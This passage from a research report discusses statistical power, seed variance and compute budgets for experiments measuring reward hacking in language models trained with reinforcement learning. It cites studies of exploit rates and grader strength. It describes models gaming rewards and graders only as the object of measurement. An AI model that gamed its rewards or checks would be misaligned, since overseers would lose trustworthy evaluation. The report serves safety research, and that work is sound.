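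### Episodes and training runs

Small exploit rates require many test episodes. To detect a difference between rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with 80% power, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, each arm needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

independent episodes. For 2% and 4% this gives $7.85\times0.058/0.0004$, or about 1,140. Rates this low are realistic when nothing in the prompt encourages cheating. With a neutral prompt, Jiang and colleagues found shortcuts in 0.9% of 4,000 attempts.

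Twenty attempts at one task tend to resemble each other, so they usually aren't independent. If the correlation between them is 0.1, each arm needs $1+19\times0.1=2.9$ times as many episodes as it would with independent attempts, or about 3,300.

All these episodes can only tell two trained models apart. For a claim about the rewards themselves, each training run counts as one observation. If the exploit rates of runs within an arm have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the average over $k$ runs with $n$ episodes each has a variance of about

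$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}+\frac{p(1-p)}{kn}.$$

Running more episodes shrinks only the second term. If $\sigma$ is 3 percentage points in both arms, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 36 runs per arm, even if the evaluator measures every run perfectly.

Real variation can be much larger. In one condition of the multiplication experiment, ten seeds ended with hacked shares of 2%, 6%, 6%, 8%, 8%, 14%, 17%, 20%, 22% and 56%. Li and colleagues calculated the exact probability of every possible answer, so none of this spread comes from testing too few episodes. The 56% run pulls the average up to 16%, while the median is 11%.

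Differences between seeds can also be mistaken for differences between rewards. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained models three times with a reward for accuracy and three times with a reward for faithful reasoning, then measured how much behavior depended on the reasoning. The accuracy runs scored 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110, and the faithfulness runs scored 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063. The averages differ by 0.056, about one standard error. Each run's result was statistically significant, so an experimenter with one run per reward could have confidently reported a large advantage for faithfulness or a small one for accuracy, depending on the seeds.

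Repeating an arm with only the seed changed measures this noise directly. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) uses such repeats as the control condition, and found that retraining moved its results about twice as much as the usual sampling error would suggest. The variation isn't always this large. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), the accuracy of coding models had a standard deviation across three seeds of 0.7 to 1.0 points at 7 billion parameters and less than 0.5 at 32 billion, and the three conditions kept their order. Hacking may vary more than accuracy, because models find an exploit in some runs and not in others. If one reward leads to hacking in half of all runs and another in a tenth, the formula for $n$ gives about 17 runs per arm, and an exact test would need somewhat more.

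A few runs can be enough when the effect is very large. Jose and Stastny had five runs in one condition and four in another, and every score in one group was higher than every score in the other. There are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of five and four, so the probability of this split by chance is 1 in 126, or about 0.008. Pairing runs by seed can reduce noise, but with five pairs the smallest possible two-sided p-value from an exact sign-flip test is 2/32, or about 0.06. The test therefore can't reach the 5% level even if all five differences point the same way. Heath also warns that common training software can give different results even with a fixed seed, so paired runs may share less of their randomness than they seem to.

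*What Broke & Why* (2026) accepts a single seed for measuring training speed if the researcher repeats the timing, but not for a 2-point gain in accuracy or a claim that a method is stable. A claim that a reward prevents hacking also needs more than one seed.

### What open models allow

Academic groups could run most of this experiment now. OLMo's developers release training data and checkpoints from different stages of training, and several of the hacking environments are public. Running the seven arms with the loopholes open and closed makes 14 conditions, and adding random rewards and fine-tuning makes 16. Ten runs of each condition would be 160 runs. At the scale of *From Rebound to Remedy*, which used 200 training steps and 256 responses per step, that is about 8.2 million responses. R1-Zero's single run produced 5.3 million, from a far larger model. Four-step episodes, several learning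 rates and a good PRM would require considerably more resources, but an experimenter could reduce the total by starting with the two extreme arms.

Other parts of this work can be done only inside frontier companies. Khalifa and colleagues point out that in the most realistic environments, checking whether a model actually did the task is expensive, takes judgment and depends on private infrastructure. Only the developers have the checkpoints from just before their large reinforcement learning runs, the graders they used and the exploits their strongest models found.

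A developer could copy a checkpoint partway through a full-scale run and train several short branches from it with different rewards, rather than repeat the whole run ten times. It could then publish the differences in exploit rate between branches without revealing how the model was built. The result would hold only for a model with that training history, and hacks that take a long time to emerge might not appear in short branches. Even without new experiments, developers could disclose how exploit rates changed across checkpoints, which loopholes they closed and when, whether any reward depended on intermediate steps, and how many runs they made.

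Results from small models are more likely to predict how larger models misbehave than how often they do. Zhang limits his conclusions to 400 steps and models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. *From Rebound to Remedy* likewise leaves larger models and other kinds of tampering to future work. A small model can't find many of the exploits that a frontier model would, so every arm of the ablation may look safer than it would in a larger one.

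The strength of the grader relative to the model could matter even more. Academic experiments often have a large model grade a small one. A frontier developer may have no grader much stronger than the model in training, and people may struggle to follow that model's steps. Repeating the tests arm and the short-credit PRM arm on models of three sizes, with the same grader, would show whether the advantage of step scores shrinks as the model gets closer to the grader in strength. If it does, an experiment on a 4-billion-parameter model with a far stronger grader would overstate how much process rewards could reduce hacking at the frontier.
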